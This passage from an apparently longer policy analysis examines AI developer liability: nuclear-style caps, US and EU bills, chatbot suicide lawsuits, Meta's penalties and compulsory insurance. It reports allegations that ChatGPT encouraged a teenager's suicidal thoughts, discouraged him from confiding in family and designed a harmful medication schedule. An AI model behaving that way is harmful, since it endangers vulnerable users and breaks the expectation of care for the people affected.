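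In return, operators must give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence, and the money to pay them is available. In the formula, the Act lowers C but raises q.

The ceiling covers about 1,160 deaths at $14 million each, or almost 11,000 at $1.5 million each, if nothing else needs compensation. No American nuclear accident has come close to the ceiling. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

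Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears the risk of damages above it. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put the subsidy at $22 million a year for each reactor, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated $600,000. These estimates depend on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened, and an estimate for AI would have the same problem.

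The second layer also weakens the incentive of the operator that causes the accident. That operator pays about $166 million per reactor, roughly 1% of the layer, and its competitors pay the rest. Halving a 1% yearly risk of a meltdown would save it, on average, less than $1 million a year in these contributions. It has other reasons to be careful, including its regulator and the potential loss of a reactor worth billions. Sharing the bill also gives operators a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants.

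### Whether to copy it for AI

Trout (2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They alone would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. In exchange, the law would cap their liability, which they would have to insure. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as they did in nuclear power.

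The running example shows how this could strengthen the incentive. With damages of $14 million per death, q of one in four and no cap, the precaution saves the developer $17.5 million a year. If the developer always paid, a cap of $3.5 billion would produce the same saving. A cap as high as the nuclear one would not limit damages in this case, so the saving would be $70 million a year.

The bargain looks worse for larger catastrophes. An attack that killed 100,000 people would cause $1.4 trillion of harm at $14 million per death. With a cap as large as the nuclear industry's, the developer would pay only about 1% of that, even if it always paid. Without a cap, it would be liable for 25% on average if q were one in four, although few companies could pay that much.

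In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) objects to the nuclear model for this reason. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, and nuclear power has turned out much safer than coal or gas, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes. Weil thinks the nuclear arrangement makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, and blames the regulations that accompanied it for almost entirely stifling nuclear energy.

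Weil presents this as a disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues, but they do not recommend a cap and cite Price-Anderson only as an example of a statute that changed liability law. They do point out that insurers typically insist on a limit to what they will pay. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore need to limit the required cover, though it could leave developers liable for any damages above that limit. This would keep most of what Trout wants from insurers and the incentive that Weil cares about. Developers would have less reason to support such a law, because they would not get a cap on their liability in return.

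### Proposals to shield AI developers

Illinois's Senate Bill 3444, as introduced in 2026, would go further than a cap by protecting developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms". The bill defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify only if it published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

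In the running example, the precaution would save a qualifying developer nothing in damages, because the incident kills 1,000 people. An accident that killed 99 people and injured nobody else would remain subject to ordinary tort law and could cost the developer almost $1.4 billion at $14 million per death. With one more death, the developer would owe nothing. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute also draws a line at 100 deaths, but makes developers strictly liable above it. If catastrophes should be treated differently, the stricter rule seems better justified, because ordinary liability is already weakest for catastrophes.

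Van der Merwe and colleagues think that shields that depend on following safety standards might be one way to balance innovation and responsibility. But they warn that such shields reduce the incentive to exceed the standards and could freeze safety practices at an early stage. This objection applies especially strongly to the Illinois bill, because publishing a report is much easier than reducing a risk.

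The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower. It would give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. Professionals would stay responsible for the advice they give. The bill excludes self-driving cars and doesn't protect reckless or wilful misconduct, according to NBC News. A patient harmed by a bad AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor, but the doctor can't redesign the model. The developer would have a reason to improve it only if doctors refused to use unsafe systems or their insurers refused to cover that use.

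Another way to shield developers is to exempt them from liability for what other people do with their models. A federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes as "light-touch" supports this exemption and calls on Congress to avoid open-ended liability. The precaution in the running example, better screening of requests for help with dangerous biology, is meant to stop misuse by other people. A complete exemption for misuse would set q to zero, so the developer would have no expected liability to reduce through screening.

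This is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not make developers liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model.

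### Proposals to extend liability

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers in federal court for negligent design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A developer would be liable for such defects even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill does not cap damages. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This addresses the Future of Life Institute's complaint that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms.

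Several of the bill's provisions would raise q. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, without proof of exactly what went wrong. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which would help people who learn late that AI was involved. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach of American courts, the victim could recover from the business that deployed the system.

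The AI LEAD Act lists death as a harm but does not set a method for valuing it or say whether damages should cover hedonic loss. Its definition of harm also includes mental anguish and lost companionship, so it might let families in New York claim for losses that their state's wrongful death statute leaves out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary from the sponsors, notes that the law would apply to suits filed after it passed, even if the harm came earlier. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) observes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which seems a small gap for software.

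Two proposals from autumn 2026 concern AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would set a standard close to negligence, making developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would in effect make developers strictly liable.

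An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would require developers and the businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as a move towards product liability. The draft would override some state AI laws but let states offer stronger protection.

Federal bills can also reduce liability by overriding state law, since most tort law comes from the states. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof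 that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue developers for breaching the new duty or whether their existing state tort claims would survive.

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had released a different draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. That draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it doesn't target AI, but a state statute that made AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes might not.

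All federal bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats then take control of Congress, and Trahan plans to pursue liability legislation again. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) suggests that any such legislation is unlikely to become law, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, thinks a crisis could improve its chances, or that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year.

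### State penalties and the European Union

California and New York cap the fines under their safety laws for the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These caps don't limit the damages that victims can claim under ordinary tort law.

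The fines are small compared with the cost of serious precautions. If complying required spending $10 million a year on safety, a developer that cared only about the fine would pay $1 million every year instead. But the laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which costs much less. The laws may do more for safety by raising q than by imposing fines, since a victim could use a developer's failure to follow its published plan as evidence.

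The European Union is ending member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. Its 1985 directive on defective products allowed caps of €70 million or more, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. Under Germany's cap, an incident that killed 1,000 people would have cost the producer at most €85,000 per death, and halving a 1% yearly risk of such an incident would have cut the producer's expected liability by at most €425,000 a year.

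The new directive, which applies from December 2026, no longer allows such limits. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect in some technically complex cases, which should raise q. It leaves the amount of compensation for grief and suffering to each country's law, so a death will still cost a developer more in some member states than in others.

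## What lawsuits have cost AI and technology companies, and what changed afterwards

No AI developer has yet had to pay damages for a catastrophe, so the evidence on how AI developers respond to lawsuits comes from smaller-scale harms. The most closely watched cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faces far larger sums over privacy and children's mental health.

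### Character.AI

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk with chatbots, many modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. By 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old Character.AI user in Colorado, died in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died three months later. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Peralta's parents sued in September 2025, and other families accused Character.AI of showing their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm and violence. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

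The parties kept the amounts confidential, so other developers can't learn from these cases what a teenager's death is likely to cost them. The settlement also means no jury will value Setzer's death or his parents' grief, and compensation for that grief would probably have made up most of the award under Florida law.

After the first suits, Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Those users could still create one-off stories and videos on the platform.

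On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. It told the court that it could not fund the business in its present form because of high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, because the company acknowledged in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

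Disney has offered $20 million for what CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes as a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, so another buyer could still acquire the platform itself. Character.AI plans an auction with Disney's offer as the starting bid, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If no sale goes through, it will close the platform.

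Families with unpaid claims may recover little from Character.AI. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the debtor. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, and people suing over a death usually share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. Character.AI has between $50 million and $100 million in assets and more than $50 million in debt, but the assets may sell for much less than their stated value.

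Suppose $15 million remains for unsecured creditors, who already have claims of $50 million. A family with a further claim of $14 million would receive about $3.3 million, and one with a claim of $1.5 million would receive about $440,000. The higher valuation helps the family, but the money comes from the other creditors. The shareholders have lost their investment either way, so the value placed on a death no longer affects them.

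Some of the people who built Character.AI had been paid before Garcia sued. In August 2024, two months before her lawsuit, Google reportedly spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that licensed the company's technology, bought out its investors and brought both founders back to Google. Google has the money to pay damages to families who have also sued it, but they would have to show that it shares responsibility. Liability insurance might also provide some money.

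### *Raine v. OpenAI* and later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They did not name a sum but asked for punitive damages and court orders requiring age checks and parental controls. In October they added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards against self-harm, which would help them show the misconduct required for punitive damages.

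OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents therefore have to show that a safer product would have prevented his death.

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them on 29 September 2025. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter settings to those who seemed under 18.

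More suits followed, including seven in November 2025. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026)). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

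The filing date could affect what these deaths cost OpenAI. A temporary California law let estates claim for a person's suffering before death. The Raines sued before it expired, so their son's estate could make that claim, but an estate that sued under California law in 2026 could not. The parents of the 15-year-old can still claim for the loss of their child's companionship, but OpenAI's expected liability for a death fell on 1 January 2026 even though its product was no safer.

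### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

Each of the main changes to the chatbots came soon after a lawsuit, but politicians, regulators and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time.

| Date | Change | Recent lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine*, one month earlier | Press coverage, a Senate hearing and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots |
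| October 2025 | Character.AI announces limits for under-18s | The Peralta suit, six weeks earlier | The same inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, introduced the day before |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | Seven suits, two months earlier | The California law takes effect |

The strongest evidence that a lawsuit led to a change is for OpenAI's parental controls, which the company promised on the day the Raines sued and which the Raines had asked for. But the suit was also front-page news that day, and OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. The timing of Character.AI's restrictions fits the Senate bill at least as well as the lawsuits.

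Character.AI's restrictions also went further than the lawsuits alone might have justified. Letting teenagers keep talking to the chatbots would have exposed the company to more claims, new statutes, fines and bad publicity. A company that gives up a whole group of users has probably weighed all of these risks together. Researchers would need internal documents, or a comparison with similar companies that weren't sued, to isolate the effect of the lawsuits.

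If expected liability works as the model of care describes, Garcia's suit in October 2024 should have made every chatbot developer more careful with teenagers, because each could see that it might be sued next. Ten months later, OpenAI still had no parental controls. It may have thought its product was different or that the suit would fail, and it may have taken other precautions that outsiders couldn't see. Still, this is some evidence that a developer responds much more to a lawsuit against itself than to one against a competitor.

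### Meta's settlement and penalty

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had hidden the harm. The states also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The deal ended a trial that had begun in California the week before, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives the total as a maximum, so Meta may pay less.

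Causation is much less in doubt here because Meta accepted product changes as terms of the settlement. It agreed to put a hard limit on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, introduce stronger age checks and limit features such as "like" counts. Some of this might have happened anyway, because Meta had already created separate accounts for teenagers after 2021 press reports on its internal research, though child safety experts and some former employees dismissed those measures as superficial.

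The second case concerns Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and used it to target advertisements in the 2016 election. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about privacy and how it handled misinformation and hate speech. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion. Meta said it would appeal and was confident of winning (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026)). Legal experts expect the penalty to shrink on appeal (Olson's *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (2026)).

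Meta had faced few large penalties before, which Olson attributes largely to Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. Legal experts say the law doesn't cover text that an AI model writes itself. If courts agree, q should be higher for a chatbot developer than it was for social media companies.

### Why penalties per violation can exceed damages for deaths

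New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, and the jury counted about 43.9 million. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, explains how the judge reached the final sum:

43.9 million × $5,000 = $219.5 billion,

which he then cut to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for at least $35 billion, while Meta had asked the judge to stop at $3.45 billion.

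The judge's order cites 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years. The violations average about 1.7 million per statement, in a state of about 2.1 million people. The total therefore rises with the size of the audience, whether or not the statements injured anyone. Meta objected that the state had not shown that a single New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The same gap in the evidence would defeat a wrongful death claim.

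$25 billion would cover about 1,800 deaths valued at $14 million each, or almost 17,000 at $1.5 million each. Under the Act's maximum, a company could owe as much for misleading 2,800 people as it would for one death valued at $14 million. If the death were valued at $1.5 million, the equivalent would be misleading 300 people, and a popular chatbot can reach that many in minutes.

Copyright claims can grow in a similar way because they are counted per work. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid $1.5 billion to authors and publishers in the largest copyright settlement in history. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The $1.5 billion total equals the damages for the 1,000 deaths in the running example at the illustrative lost-earnings figure.

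Large penalties don't necessarily give a developer a reason to prevent deaths. Suppose a developer tells two million users that its model is safe for teenagers, and a court later finds the statement misleading. At $5,000 per user, the penalty is $10 billion, regardless of how many teenagers die. The developer could avoid the penalty by making the model safe enough for the statement to be true, but deleting the statement would cost far less. California's new law on companion chatbots is better suited to preventing harm. It requires safeguards for suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

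The New Mexico penalty is also hard to predict from other states' settlements. Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each. If the penalty survives, New Mexico, which refused to settle, will account for 98% of the combined total. A company looking at the typical settlement could easily have concluded that its financial risk was small.

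### How delay weakens the incentive

Many of the facts behind the New Mexico penalty became public nearly ten years before the judge imposed it. A company discounts a distant bill much as courts discount a victim's future earnings. If damages D are due in T years and the company's discount rate is r, their weight in today's decision is

D / (1 + r)^T.

At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 39 cents today. The table applies the same rate to four cases.

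| Case | Period measured | Years | Weight of $1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character.AI* | Setzer's death to the settlement | 2 | 83 cents |
| Meta, children's mental health | Press reports on internal research to the settlement | 5 | 62 cents |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Crash to the jury verdict | 6.3 | 55 cents |
| Meta, New Mexico | Many facts becoming public to the penalty | Nearly 10 | About 39 cents |

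These figures are generous because Tesla appealed its verdict and Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico penalty. The conduct also began before the public learned of it.

Delay in paying damages can change the developer's decision in the running example. At $14 million per death and with q at one in four, the $10 million precaution saves the developer $17.5 million a year if it pays damages immediately. If the developer pays ten years after an incident, the saving is worth $6.7 million, and it skips the precaution. The break-even delay is just under six years. At $1.5 million per death, the same ten-year delay reduces the saving from $1.9 million to about $700,000.

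Courts could correct for this by adding interest from the date of the harm at the company's own discount rate. Without it, total damages would have to be

h · (1 + r)^T / q

to give the right incentive. For a ten-year delay at 10% and a q of one in four, that is 10.4 times the harm. Punitive damages at nine times compensation bring the total to only ten times the harm, so delay uses up the room that the ratio would otherwise leave.

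Once a court has ruled, interest can remove the financial benefit of delaying payment. Meta's bill in New Mexico grows by 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day, until it pays. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thinks an appeal could take three or four years. After four years the bill would be $40 billion, which is worth about $27 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Meta gains nothing by appealing just to delay payment, though it could gain a lot if the appeal succeeds. But the interest does not make up for the decade before the judgment. Inflation also erodes the penalty, since New Mexico has not raised the $5,000 limit in more than 50 years.

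Delay may weaken the incentive further if the people making decisions don't expect to be there when the company has to pay. Sheryl Sandberg, who made many of the statements that the New Mexico judge cited, has left Meta. Character.AI's founders left before Garcia sued. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's growth may value a penalty ten years away at much less than 39 cents on the dollar.

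### The sums compared with revenue

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. The settlement is about 8% of that, or a month's revenue, and the New Mexico penalty is about 12%. The settlement is also about 1% of the $1.4 trillion in penalties that Meta had earlier said in a court filing it could face in the states' case. Legal experts thought penalties that large were unlikely or impossible.

Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate of revenue, it takes in $1.5 million in about 12 minutes and $14 million in less than two hours. For Character.AI, $14 million would be between 14% and 28% of its stated assets.

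A precaution that saves $14 million in expected damages is worth $14 million to a company however rich it is, and the company should buy it if it costs less. A single death may therefore still give Anthropic enough reason to be careful, even if the damages are small compared with its revenue. Revenue does matter in other ways. Senior managers may not notice a claim that the company can pay out of an hour or two of sales. If safety means keeping a profitable model off the market, the lost revenue is part of the cost of the precaution and can be far larger than the damages for a few deaths.

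In the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model release if testing raised concerns, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that a severe incident could expose it to liability and regulatory costs, and that insurers might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. About 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

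These warnings are weak evidence that expected liability affects Anthropic's spending on safety. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something. A warning that costs could be enormous is also not an estimate of how likely they are. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

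The warnings could also help plaintiffs win punitive damages, as the carmakers' risk analyses did, though a defendant could reply that it discussed the risks openly because it was working to reduce them. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour. But a public company can't stay silent about known risks, because investors may sue if its prospectus omits them. Companies that sell shares to the public may therefore keep publishing some warnings that they would otherwise drop for fear of injury claims.

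## Harms larger than the company can pay for, and compulsory insurance

A company cannot lose more than it has. If victims could collect at most A from a developer, a bill of twice A costs its owners no more than a bill of A. The developer's expected liability for a harm is therefore

p · q · min(D, A).

A company that can't pay its damages in full is judgment-proof, as Character.AI may turn out to be. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) summarizes Shavell's 1986 conclusion that people and companies whose possible liability exceeds their assets take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity.

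The limit works like a damage cap, except that it covers all claims against the company together and the owners can lower it. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion operates the system from the running example. At $14 million per death, the incident does $14 billion of harm, but the start-up can lose only $1 billion. Even if it always has to pay, halving the 1% yearly risk saves it an expected $5 million a year, which is half the cost of the precaution. The precaution would be worth buying only if the start-up had at least $2 billion to lose, or $8 billion if its chance of having to pay (q) were one in four.

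Having little to lose also makes care slightly cheaper, a point that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits to Randolph Beard. If an accident would ruin a company, the money it spends on care is money it might have lost anyway. If the chance of ruin is p, each dollar of care effectively costs the company 1 − p dollars. That is 50 cents when ruin is as likely as not, but 99 cents in the running example.

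### Where the assets run out

Dividing A by the damages per death gives the number of deaths at which a developer's money runs out. Suppose, for illustration, that a large developer could pay $300 billion. That is more than twice the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in autumn 2026, and Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the hundreds of billions each. The money would run out at about 21,000 deaths if damages were $14 million per death, and at 200,000 deaths if they were $1.5 million.

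| Deaths | Developer pays at $1.5 million per death | Developer pays at $14 million per death | Share of the harm paid, at $14 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.5 billion | $14 billion | 100% |
| 20,000 | $30 billion | $280 billion | 100% |
| 100,000 | $150 billion | $300 billion | 21% |
| 200,000 | $300 billion | $300 billion | 11% |
| 1 million | $300 billion | $300 billion | 2% |

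Up to about 21,000 deaths, damages based on the value of a statistical life give the developer more than nine times the incentive to invest in safety that damages based on lost earnings do. Beyond that point the gap narrows, because the developer already owes all it can pay under the first measure, while each further death adds $1.5 million to what it pays under the second. From 200,000 deaths on, the developer owes at least as much as it can pay under both measures, so the choice between them no longer affects its expected liability.

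With punitive damages, the money runs out at a lower death toll. If q is one in four, the 1/q rule calls for $56 million per death, so $300 billion covers about 5,400 deaths. For larger harms, the multiplier can't fully make up for the cases in which the company pays nothing.

The thresholds would be higher if a company could pay out its whole market value. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That would cover 125,000 deaths at $14 million each, or about 1.2 million at $1.5 million each.

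But a company could not pay anything like its market value after a disaster. Its share price reflects expected profits, which would fall as customers left and governments restricted the product. The company could raise money by selling new shares, but only at the lower price. Trout adds that much of what AI start-ups own is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, because it consists of algorithms, brands and staff knowledge. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so the staff can leave, as more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to do in 2023 after the board removed Sam Altman. If a disaster destroyed 80% of Anthropic's value, the remaining $350 billion would cover 25,000 deaths at $14 million each, or about 233,000 at $1.5 million.

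The threat of losing market value gives shareholders a reason to want care, apart from any damages. If a disaster with a 1% yearly chance would wipe out $1.4 trillion of market value, halving the risk is worth $7 billion a year to them before counting any damages. Trout criticises the standard model of judgment-proofness for ignoring this incentive by assuming that a company cares only about its current assets and not its future profits. The criticism is fair for disasters that the public would blame on one rich company, but the threat of losing market value doesn't help with harms that nobody traces to their source. It also gives the company no reason to make a ruinous disaster smaller, because shareholders who would lose everything in a disaster that killed 100,000 people would lose nothing more if it killed a million.

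### How owners can put less at risk

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Victims usually can't reach money that the company has already paid out in dividends or salaries. A parent company can also shield its assets by placing a dangerous activity in a subsidiary, because courts rarely make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts. If a developer worth $1 trillion ran the system in the running example through a subsidiary with $1 billion, the precaution's yearly value to the developer would fall from $70 million to $5 million, even though the danger would be the same.

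Boomhower describes other ways a company can limit what accident victims are able to collect. It can stay small, contract out its riskiest work to small firms, or dissolve before the claims arrive. It can also borrow against everything it owns, so that secured lenders are paid before accident victims.

Companies can also sell the liability along with the asset. American oil and gas wells need to be plugged with cement when they stop producing, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with little revenue are especially likely to be sold, and to go to companies with low revenue. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly license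 a model to a company with little money that used it where the risk of lawsuits was highest.

Small developers need no such arrangements. A developer with $50 million can pay for three deaths if each is valued at $14 million, or 33 if each is valued at $1.5 million. If it can cheaply adapt a powerful model that someone else trained, it may be able to cause far more harm than that.

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. The person who strips out its safeguards may own almost nothing, so victims would have to look to the original developer for compensation. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its Llama models. The threat of liability matters much more to Meta, which can pay, than to a small laboratory. Victims may be unable to enforce judgments against foreign developers at all. Weil suggests a treaty under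 which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

### Evidence from Texas oil and gas

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), a study of Texas oil and gas producers, provides some of the best evidence on judgment-proof companies. An unplugged well can pollute groundwater, but plugging it costs money and earns nothing. Many producers went out of business without plugging their wells, leaving the state with "orphan" wells. In 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, most often because the company no longer existed.

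A 2001 law required every producer to hold a bond. Producers could deposit their own money, but 97% of bonded producers bought a bond from an insurer or bank, which promised to pay the state if the producer disappeared without cleaning up. A $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells, and a $250,000 bond could cover more than 100. Most producers paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, while those with weak finances or poor safety records could pay over 15%. In Boomhower's example, a safe producer with five wells pays $330 a year and a risky one pays $2,475.

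Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, on a date set by when they had first registered. Otherwise similar companies therefore came under the rule in different months, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had a bond with those that did not need one yet. The table gives the main results, with details from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

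| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry in a year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Well blowouts | Down 69%, or 51% measured against Louisiana |

As the theory predicts, the effects were concentrated among small producers. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7% left in both years. Violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Most of the departing companies' production went to larger companies with better environmental records. In the 2015 version of the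 study, blowouts and violations also fell among the companies that stayed, although the estimate for violations was imprecise.

The evidence that the rule made companies leave is stronger than the evidence that it reduced accidents. The staggered renewal dates isolate the rule's effect on which companies left and how much they produced, but the accident evidence comes mainly from comparing the years before and after the law. Boomhower found no other change in Texas rules that seemed likely to explain the improvement, and the comparison with Louisiana makes a national cause less plausible.

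Boomhower also cites a study by Alberini and Austin that compared toxic releases across states. Accidents were less likely under strict liability, except among the smallest companies. Strict liability seems to have little effect on companies that can't pay damages, which matters for proposals to impose it on AI developers without also ensuring that they can pay.

### From a remote liability to a yearly premium

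Suppose the law lets the $1 billion start-up run its system only if it holds $14 billion of liability insurance. If there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that kills 1,000 people, and victims' families always recover full damages of $14 million per death, the insurer expects to pay an average of $140 million a year. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, this is the premium. The start-up now pays for the risk every year, although most years pass without an incident.

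As with insurance against punitive damages, the incentive survives only if the insurer can see the precaution and lower the premium in return.

| Situation | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance (average damages paid) | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
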